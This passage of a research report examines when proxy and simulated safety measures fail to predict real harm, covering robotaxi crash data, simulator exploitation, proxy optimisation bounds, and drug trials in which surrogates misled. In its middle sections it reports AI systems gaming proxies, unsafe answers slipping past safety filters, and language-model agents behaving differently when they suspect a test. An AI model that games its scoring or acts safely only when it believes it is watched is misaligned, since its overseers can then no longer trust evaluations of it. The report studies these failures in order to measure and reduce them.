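The human benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, it also raises the human rate for injuries of any kind. It does not adjust the rates for the other two outcomes for underreporting.

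Waymo's software does better than human drivers in both the reconstructions and the service record. However, the reconstructions start from situations in which people had died, so almost any change in driving has a good chance of producing a better result. They also leave out crashes that the software would cause in situations that human drivers handle well. The service record includes both kinds of crash, whoever is at fault, but it is not yet a good measure of deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate of fatal crashes at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's whole mileage, too few for a precise comparison.

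The software has also changed substantially since 2021. Results from one company's software cannot show whether policies that do better in the reconstructions cause fewer injuries on the road.

Analysts have objected that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare, according to Quartz (2026). The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it is easier than beating a sober driver in a new car. Waymo says that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable but that nobody has good figures for how far they drive. Waymo's adjustment also doesn't account for the time of day.

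Insurance data partly address the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% below those of all human drivers and 90% below those of people driving latest-generation vehicles.

Waymo's comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not list an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. If a driverless car made a bus brake so hard that its standing passengers fell, as happened with the delivery robot in Tallinn, those injuries would not count unless the bus also hit the car. The same omission applies to human drivers, so it biases the comparison only if driverless cars cause more or fewer such incidents than people do.

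These issues seem unlikely to account for an 82% reduction in injury crashes, but they make the exact percentage less certain and limit how far the result applies to freeways, snow or cities that Waymo has not mapped.

### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for every workplace accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Its defenders argue that the same careless acts and faulty equipment cause all three kinds of accident, and that luck determines which kind occurs. If so, reducing near misses should reduce deaths in proportion. Critics reply that the worst accidents often have different causes, such as high speed or an unusual combination of failures, so an employer can prevent many cut fingers without preventing any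 deaths.

Minor and severe accidents can rise and fall together simply because the amount of driving changes, so a stable ratio between them would not settle the dispute. Li and colleagues cite two conditions that other researchers set for using near-crashes in place of crashes. Near-crashes and crashes should have similar causal mechanisms, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Statistical studies mostly test the second condition, and checking the first requires investigating individual crashes.

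Waymo's figures allow a rough test of whether the ratio of serious or fatal crashes to all injury crashes stays the same when the driver changes. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with an injury, of which 3 were serious or fatal, or 1 in 61. Over the same distance, the human benchmark implies about 1,024, of which 58 would be serious or fatal, or 1 in 18. At the human ratio, about 10 of Waymo's 183 would have been serious or fatal, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be under 1%.

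Some of the difference may come from record-keeping. Waymo reports every alleged injury, however slight, and doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has the police report. The correction for unreported injuries has the opposite effect, because it adds minor crashes to the human total and makes the human ratio look milder than it does in the raw police figures.

The mix of crash types also differed. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes made up about a sixth of the human total and nearly half of Waymo's. If they tend to be milder, this difference would explain much of the change in the ratio.

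Minor and serious injuries fell together, as the triangle predicts, but serious ones fell much further, so both sides have some support. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that in an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles, police-reported crashes were 55% below the human rate and crashes with an injury were 80% below it, so less severe events understated the benefit there too. If a policy mainly avoided minor scrapes, they could instead overstate it.

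Near misses and injuries are more likely to share causes within one type of crash than across all types. Following too closely leads to hard braking, dented bumpers and neck injuries, so a count of short gaps between vehicles should help predict all three, but it doesn't help predict injuries to cyclists who skid on wet leaves. In Sweden, over 80% of serious injuries to cyclists come from falls and impacts that involve no contact with another road user, according to SAFER's *Surrogate Measures of Safety for Single Bicycle Crashes*. A count of conflicts between road users would miss nearly all of these. Comparing near misses with injuries separately for each type of crash would avoid some of these errors, though it would leave fewer injuries in each group.

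### Harm after the first impact

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash in a report attached to a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024). A human-driven Nissan struck the woman first and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi began braking about a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped.

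The stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car's software had lost track of the woman's position and classified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to pull over to the edge of the road after a side collision, rather than make an emergency stop and stay there as it would have after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software failed to detect this because of an error in its map. The car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

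Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), an independent analysis, argues instead that the taxi had several ways to avoid the first impact. There is no such dispute over the dragging. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the manoeuvre that dragged her was itself a safety feature, meant to get a damaged car out of traffic.

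The woman survived with severe injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's permit, found that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The finding goes no further because the Nissan and the taxi's first impact had already hurt her.

A count of collisions records one event here, whether the taxi then stays put or drives on. Speed at impact is also the same in both cases, and a simulator that ends each run at first contact would stop before the pullover. Near misses could not have exposed the fault either, because it lay in what the software did after a collision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation, lists 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's cars and pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused an injury.

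Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and told the regulator that with the update, the car would have stayed still after hitting the pedestrian. In a simulation of that night, the collision count would be one for both the old and new versions.

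## What changes when the simulated cost is trained on or recognised as a test

A simulator that predicts reality well for existing policies can still mislead engineers when they train a new policy in it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), from Google Research, calls it "simulator exploitation" when a policy performs very well in simulation but fails in the real world.

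*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the scoring from flaws in the simulated world, though the distinction isn't sharp. Leaving heat out of the cost is a flaw in the scoring, which a designer fixes by changing the cost. The wall-sliding in Habitat was a flaw in the simulated world, and fixing it meant changing the simulator.

### A robot that hardly ever fell in simulation

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports an extreme case. A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands, then uses its own predictions as input to predict further ahead. Singh trained several on a 200-second recording of a four-legged robot walking, and trained policies inside them. At most 0.2% of the runs in these simulators ended in a fall. Singh then ran policies from three of the simulators in a conventional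 physics model of the robot, 80 times each, and they fell every time.

The recording contained no falls, so the simulators had no examples of a fall to learn from. Training also took the policies' states and commands far from the recording, 6.6 to 7.9 times further than those of a policy that walks well.

A more accurate simulator did not solve the problem. Singh took a published simulator that had produced walking policies and briefly trained 18 copies of it on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted a competent walker's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. This is probably because a policy in training does not move like a competent walker, so accuracy on the walker's states does not help train it. Singh tested only one robot, in simulation, so fall rates on a real machine could differ.

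### How far a correlation carries over to a new policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a limit on how much a correlation measured on one policy can guarantee about another. Suppose engineers have measured both the simulated and real costs of a reference policy. Let $z_{\text{sim}}$ and $z_{\text{real}}$ be these costs at each step, negated so that higher means safer, then shifted and scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Their correlation under that policy is $r$, which must be positive.

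Now split the simulated score into a part that follows the real score and a remainder $e$:

$$z_{\text{sim}} = r\,z_{\text{real}} + e.$$

Under the reference policy, $e$ averages zero and has variance $1-2r^2+r^2=1-r^2$. Let $G_{\text{sim}}$ and $G_{\text{real}}$ be the average scores of a new policy $\pi$, which are its improvements over the reference policy. Then

$$G_{\text{sim}} = r\,G_{\text{real}} + \mathbb{E}_\pi[e].$$

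Training can raise $G_{\text{sim}}$ by making the policy safer or by steering it towards situations where $e$ is high. How much it can gain from $e$ depends on how differently the new policy spends its time. Let $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu(x)$ be the shares of time that the reference policy and the new policy spend in situation $x$, meaning a state together with an action, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. Because $e$ averages zero under $\mu_0$,

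$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]=\sum_x \sqrt{\mu_0(x)}\,e(x)\cdot\frac{\mu(x)-\mu_0(x)}{\sqrt{\mu_0(x)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_x\frac{(\mu(x)-\mu_0(x))^2}{\mu_0(x)}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits. Rearranging gives

$$G_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big[G_{\text{sim}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big].$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the simulated score improves by 1. With a divergence of 1, the real score improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the new policy could be less safe than the old one. Other correlations give these guarantees for the same simulated gain:

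| Correlation $r$ | Guarantee at divergence 1 | Guarantee at divergence 4 | Divergence at which the guarantee reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | −1.46 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 10.3 |

Divergence grows quickly when a new policy does more of something the reference policy rarely did. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time on crosswalks and the new one spends 11%, with the rest of its time divided in the same proportions, the divergence is about 1. At 21% it is about 4. If the new policy does something the reference policy never did, the divergence is infinite, so the bound provides no guarantee.

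The bound assumes that both scores apply to the same situations and that a policy visits those situations equally often in simulation and in reality. It therefore covers errors in what the cost counts but not errors in the dynamics, which the simulation-lemma bound covers. If both kinds of error are present, neither bound is enough on its own.

The $r$ in the formula also differs from the SRCC, which compares average scores across several policies. Here $r$ compares the two signals from moment to moment under a single policy, and it can be much lower. If people get hurt only in collisions, and one collision in a hundred hurts somebody, the correlation between collisions and injuries is about 0.1. At a divergence of 1, the bound could then guarantee an improvement of at most 0.05 standard deviations. A collision count may still be a useful guide to injuries, but this theorem can't show it.

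### What happens under optimisation

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in several simulated tasks, each with a true goal and a proxy, a stand-in for the goal that the policy trains on. In one, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The goal is short journeys for everyone and the proxy is average speed, and under ordinary driving the two go together. A policy trained only on average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic on the motorway flow freely while the cars behind the blockage stood still. In an insulin-dosing task, the goal was the patient's health and the proxy gave priority to cheap treatment. The true scores, where higher is better, were:

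| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Proxy with a penalty on divergence | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Penalising divergence beat the reference policy in all three tasks. However, these results use the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing it requires the true score, which an engineer training a robot doesn't have. Penalising differences in individual actions, a more common method, did not help with insulin. A slightly smaller dose each time can eventually push glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

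*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies the same pressure on a safety filter. A language model wrote up to 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts. A safety model rejected the answers it rated unsafe, a reward model picked the best of the rest, and a separate classifier judged whether the pick was safe. When the language model wrote one answer per prompt, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. When it wrote 256, 13.4% of the picks were unsafe. In most of those cases a safe answer had also passed the filter, but the reward model scored an unsafe one higher.

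Selecting from more answers does not always make the result less safe. When Wachi and colleagues used a different reward model with the same answers and filter, the unsafe share fell to 6.8% at 256 answers. The outcome depends on whether the top-scoring unsafe answers that pass the filter score higher than the top-scoring safe ones. In a toy example, only 1% of candidates were unsafe and passed the filter, but their scores varied much more widely. Their share of the picks rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. A robot company takes a similar risk if it generates many policies, discards those over a simulated cost budget and deploys the one with the highest reward.

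Training on a score may have a similar effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for a related model trained with reinforcement learning. This result is suggestive but covers only one pair of models.

### Remedies

Staying close to a policy with a known record limits the damage. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for their filter. If 1% of the answers that pass are unsafe, a selection rule with a divergence of 1 can raise that share to at most about 11%. But staying close cannot remove the filter's existing mistakes, and it can prevent improvement. With the second reward model, a selection rule that stayed close picked unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection.

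Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) try to avoid that trade-off in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their method forecasts how training would go with and without each new piece of experience, scores both forecasts with a frozen estimate of future reward, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the score. It reduced exploitation in seven simulated tasks while the policies kept improving at the intended goal. The frozen estimate has to be reasonably good from the start, because it determines which experience the policy can learn from.

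Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, keeps a candidate policy close to the current one and tests it on real data. Engineers estimate the candidate's cost by reweighting recorded runs of the current policy, which stays in use on the street. If the candidate would have been twice as likely to take the actions that led to a collision, that collision counts double. The weights multiply from step to step, so a run of 50 actions that are each 10% more likely under the candidate gets a weight of about 117, and the estimate becomes very noisy. Keeping the candidate close to the current policy reduces this noise by keeping the weights near 1.

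The candidate must not have trained on the runs used to test it. Even then, a long series of unsafe candidates would eventually include one that passes by luck, so Dejavu spreads a fixed allowance for error over all future tests. In three tasks, it stayed within the allowance and earned more reward than SPiDR, though the tasks used a simulator in place of the real world. Dejavu assumes that runs are independent and conditions don't change, which may not be true on a city street.

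Holding out a second simulator requires much less real data. Singh used a physics model this way, and it exposed falls that the learned simulators had missed. Singh first tested the model with a policy known to walk well, which fell in only 1 of 80 runs. A second simulator helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If engineers keep whichever policy scores best in the second simulator, they start selecting policies that benefit from its errors as well.

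Engineers can also keep the evaluation measure out of training. Every answer that Wachi and colleagues' system picked had passed the safety filter, so measuring safety with that filter would have given an unsafe share of zero throughout. Only the separate classifier detected the increase in unsafe answers. A household-robot company could train on contact counts and evaluate on damage scores, but a policy that exploits the simulator's contact physics might do well on both measures.

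Singh also found that a penalty on disagreement, similar to the one As and colleagues use, can fail. In one learned simulator, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each run immediately. The average run shrank from 228 steps to 1.

Of these remedies, only Dejavu gives a guarantee that does not depend on how good a simulator is. It looks like the strongest option for a company that already has a safe policy on the street, if each new candidate policy is a small change.

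### Volkswagen's emissions software

A system can also score well because it detects the test. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. The US regulator, the EPA, issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015 (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

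Only measurements in normal driving could reveal the gap between the cars' laboratory and road emissions. Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same reassuring result, because the cars really did emit little in the laboratory. Records from other manufacturers' cars would not have helped either, because even close agreement between laboratory and road emissions in cars without such software does not extend to a car that can detect the test.

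A robot could develop a similar fault without anyone intending it. If a policy trains on simulated images with a safety cost, and later on real images without one, it could learn to be careful only when the images look simulated.

### Language-model agents that recognise tests

Language-model agents sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and researchers can count how often. *SayDo* (2026) put such models in charge of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. When their reasoning was visible, the models seemed to suspect an evaluation in 19% of single-turn runs and 6% of runs where they controlled the robot step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it showed suspicion and 39% of the others.

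Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because an obviously dangerous request could make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. In one run, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated evaluation, then poured the liquid anyway. If suspicion did cause the whole difference and appeared in a fifth of a model's runs, the measured unsafe rate would be 36%, compared with 39% without suspicion. The error would be larger if models often recognised tests without mentioning it.

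Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes agents that carried out a harmful task in a simulated setting while warning against doing the same in the real world. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that, in a majority of runs, most of the models it tested considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. A model may misbehave more than it would in deployment if it thinks nothing real is at stake, or less if it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

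The best comparison of simulated and real use is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted misbehaviour in those replies and later in the released model's real ones. Across 60 pairs of predicted and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

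Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A harder test is whether the simulation predicts each rate better than assuming it will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, barely better than chance. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

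The worst prediction was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test set-up and the live service.

They also measured how recognisable each setting was. One measure is how often a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified a conversation as a test, and the other is how often the tested model's own reasoning showed that it suspected a test of its alignment:

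| Setting | Classified as a test | Suspicion in the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% |

Models flagged simulated conversations built from real ones as tests about as often as they flagged real use, but they easily recognised the purpose-built tests. These results don't show how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Researchers would need to give a model the same task in a form it recognises as a test and a form it doesn't. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes a step towards this by running tasks from real coding work inside test software, which helps separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the software around it.

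OpenAI has also warned that training could make the problem worse. If developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests, they may keep selecting for models that misbehave only when unmonitored.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate than chat because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses for coding agents used inside OpenAI. At first, another model mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulating model had the original run, the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only network access. A delivery company could use this method by starting simulated trips from moments recorded on its own routes. The situations would then be a realistic mix, but the company would still have to simulate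 how pedestrians react when the new policy does something the old one did not.

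## Drug trials in which a surrogate misled, and some in which it did not

Few robotics experiments have measured both a simulated cost and the injuries it stands for. Medicine has many equivalent experiments, because researchers who improved a surrogate sometimes followed their patients long enough to count fractures, heart attacks and deaths. In several of those trials, the surrogate improved as planned but the patients did no better, or died more often.

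### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers (ventricular premature beats). Survivors who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly, and by the early 1980s doctors had drugs that could suppress them. Beta blockers, which also calm the heart's rhythm, had already reduced deaths after heart attacks, though nobody knew whether the calmer rhythm was the reason. Suppressing the extra beats seemed likely to save lives.

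In a pilot study that began in 1982, researchers gave 500 patients one of four drugs or a placebo to test whether the drugs suppressed the beats effectively and safely. The results were good enough for a full trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, according to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

The researchers looked for patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. Patients also needed at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder and a weakened heart, measured by the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. It had to be 55% or less within 90 days of the heart attack, and 40% or less after that. The researchers excluded anyone whose irregular rhythm caused fainting, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression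 Trial* (2010). The patients therefore had few or no symptoms, and the main reason to treat them was to prevent deaths.

Before the comparison began, each patient openly tried the drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) to find one that reduced extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. Of the 2,309 patients, 1,727 had their extra beats suppressed, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only people whose extra beats had already responded to treatment, which favored the surrogate.

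According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped giving them. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The risk of death was therefore 2.4 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

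Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. It killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. But nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so researchers who tracked only those would have seen little sign of harm. This fits poorly with the accident triangle's assumption that minor and fatal events rise and fall together.

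Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. It happened with other drugs too. The researchers continued with moricizine alone and had to stop that trial early as well, because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe a similar trial of d-sotalol, a rhythm drug that works on a different channel in heart cells. In that trial, 5.0% of patients taking the drug died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

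One proposed explanation is that encainide and flecainide made it easier for a dangerous rhythm to sustain itself. A heartbeat spreads through the muscle as an electrical wave, and muscle that has just fired needs a moment to recover before it can fire again. Normally the wave dies out when it runs out of muscle that is ready to fire. Around a scar, it can travel in a loop. If the muscle at the starting point has recovered by the time the wave returns, the wave goes round again, and may keep going. The shortest loop in which this can happen is

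$$\text{minimum loop length} = \text{speed of the wave} \times \text{recovery time}.$$

If the wave travels at 50 cm per second and the muscle recovers in 0.3 seconds, the loop has to be longer than 15 cm. Halving the speed without changing the recovery time reduces that minimum to 7.5 cm, and a damaged heart has more places for a short loop than for a long one. Both drugs slow the wave, so they could prevent most extra beats while making each remaining one more likely to start a fatal rhythm. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Lane and Tinker mention others, including a build-up of the drugs in the body.

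Cardiologists accept the result but still disagree about which patients it applies to. Guidelines later advised against flecainide for patients with many kinds of structural heart disease, including some that the trial never tested. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, object that nearly four-fifths of the trial's patients enrolled within 30 days of a heart attack, and that more than a third had received no treatment to reopen or bypass a blocked artery. Modern patients with stable disease may face much less risk.

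The evidence for that is mostly observational. Karakasis and colleagues cite a study of patients with stable coronary disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. Over three years, 9.1% of those on flecainide died, compared with 19.3% of matched patients on other rhythm drugs. But doctors chose who got which drug, and may have given flecainide to healthier people in ways the matching missed. In another study, patients with obstructed arteries did much worse on drugs of flecainide's class than on sotalol. Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025), in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, also favour wider use but say randomised trials are urgently needed. Even if both reviews are right about flecainide, they do not support the original inference, because none of this evidence shows that suppressing symptomless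 extra beats after a heart attack saves lives.

### Better cholesterol, denser bone

Torcetrapib seemed to improve two surrogates. It blocks a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood, which raises HDL ("good") cholesterol and lowers LDL ("bad") cholesterol. Researchers enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%.

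The trial was meant to last an average of four and a half years, but the researchers ended it after a median of 550 days. By then, 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib had had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 5.0% of those not taking it. In the torcetrapib group, 1.2% of patients had died, compared with 0.8% in the other group. The hazard ratio for death, which compares the rates of death over time in the two groups, was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19).

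Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, compared with 0.9 in the other group, which made blood pressure the most obvious possible cause of the harm. But the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 1.5% of the patients whose pressure rose little or not at all died, compared with 0.9% of those whose pressure rose more. Blood pressure may still have contributed, because the two sets of patients may have differed in other ways. Aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, also rose with the drug and is another possible cause, but nobody has established what caused the harm.

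Cholesterol levels could not have predicted much of this harm, because more than half of the excess deaths were not cardiovascular. The torcetrapib group had 49 cardiovascular deaths and 40 from other causes, compared with 35 and 20 in the other group.

With sodium fluoride, the surrogate was a physical property of the very thing that breaks. Low bone density goes with more fractures, and fluoride makes bone denser. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic randomly assigned 202 women with osteoporosis, all of whom had already fractured a vertebra, to fluoride or a placebo for four years. Everyone also took calcium. These were the results:

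| | Fluoride | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| New fractures of the spine | 163 | 136 |
| Fractures elsewhere | 72 | 24 |

Compared with placebo, fluoride raised median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 10% to 12% at two places in the hip. The difference in spinal fractures could easily be due to chance, but the difference in other fractures is too large to be due to chance.

A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, but the bone's strength also depends on where that mineral is and how it is arranged. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the skeleton more fragile. The drug added mineral to the spongy bone that fills the vertebrae, but the hard outer bone in the forearm lost 4% of its density, which a scan of the spine alone would have missed.

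The pattern held up in other trials. *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) pooled them and found that fluoride made the lower spine denser without reducing fractures there, and that higher doses led to more fractures elsewhere.

### Bevacizumab and accelerated approval

Regulators must decide how to use a surrogate before anyone knows whether it will mislead. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant a drug standard approval based on a validated surrogate. If the surrogate is only reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, the FDA may grant accelerated approval, and the company must then run confirmatory trials while doctors prescribe the drug.

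In *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues estimate that surrogates supported about 60% of the FDA's approvals of new drugs and biologics over the past two decades. They add that most of the surrogates behind the agency's approvals lacked high-level evidence of validation.

The agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a drug make their own judgements about surrogates, and they disagree. Germany's agency requires a minimum correlation between a surrogate and the outcome. Advice written for its British counterpart suggests that a fixed cut-off may be unnecessary, and that the agency should consider what the surrogate predicts and how uncertain that prediction is.

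Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, is an example of a drug that received accelerated approval. It blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels. *Paclitaxel plus Bevacizumab versus Paclitaxel Alone for Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Miller, Wang and colleagues, 2007) compared the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with and without bevacizumab in 722 women with advanced breast cancer. The main measure was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The median was 11.8 months with bevacizumab and 5.9 months without it.

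Median overall survival hardly differed, at 26.7 and 25.2 months. More patients on bevacizumab were alive after a year (81.2% against 73.4%), but the difference did not last. The hazard ratio for death over the whole trial was 0.88, which could be due to chance.

The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval. The agency granted accelerated approval anyway in February 2008, on condition that two trials already under way, AVADO and RIBBON1, confirmed the benefit. Pazdur (2010), in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, compares their results with the FDA's own figures for the original trial, E2100:

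| Trial and chemotherapy | Gain in median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio for progression |
|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.48 |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 0.9 months | 0.62 |
| RIBBON1, taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 months | 0.64 |
| RIBBON1, capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.69 |

Bevacizumab slowed progression in every comparison, but by much less in the later trials. Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, suggested that the first result may have been high by chance, because the agency's figures came from an interim analysis with 65% of the planned events. Miller and colleagues published a final hazard ratio of 0.60, which was already closer to those of the later trials. Engineers who release a policy because of one unusually good simulated result can likewise expect later results to be worse.

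Even the smaller effect might have justified the drug if patients had lived longer or felt better. None of four trials in breast cancer found a significant gain in survival, and Genentech, the drug's maker, had no evidence that patients felt better. About 80% of the recorded progressions in the three trials above were based on tumour measurements, mainly from scans, and the patients had few symptoms when they joined, so a delay in progression did not necessarily mean less pain. The drug also raised the risk of bleeding, perforated organs, strokes and heart attacks, and in his memo Pazdur attributed the deaths of 0.8% to 1.2% of patients to it.

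Advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal after a hearing in June 2011, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision*. The FDA revoked the drug's approval for breast cancer that November, according to PBS NewsHour's *FDA Revokes Avastin Approval* (2011). The agency took almost four years to reverse the approval, even though both confirmatory trials were already running when it approved the drug for that use.

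In metastatic breast cancer, bevacizumab's delay of progression on scans did not justify the inference that patients would live longer or better. This does not make bevacizumab a failed drug. The FDA's 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio for death in E2100 ran from 0.72 to 1.05, which leaves room for a modest survival benefit, and the drug kept its approvals for several other cancers when the agency proposed to withdraw the one for breast cancer.

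### Why surrogates fail

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew a diagram of the ways a surrogate can mislead. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints it, and DeMets's *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* presents it alongside a list of treatments that went wrong. A simulated cost can fail in the same ways.

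Some surrogates are off the causal path, which means that they are signs of the disease and play no part in the harm it does. A badly damaged heart may produce both extra beats and sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats does nothing about the damage. (This would explain why the heart drugs brought no benefit, but not why they killed people.)

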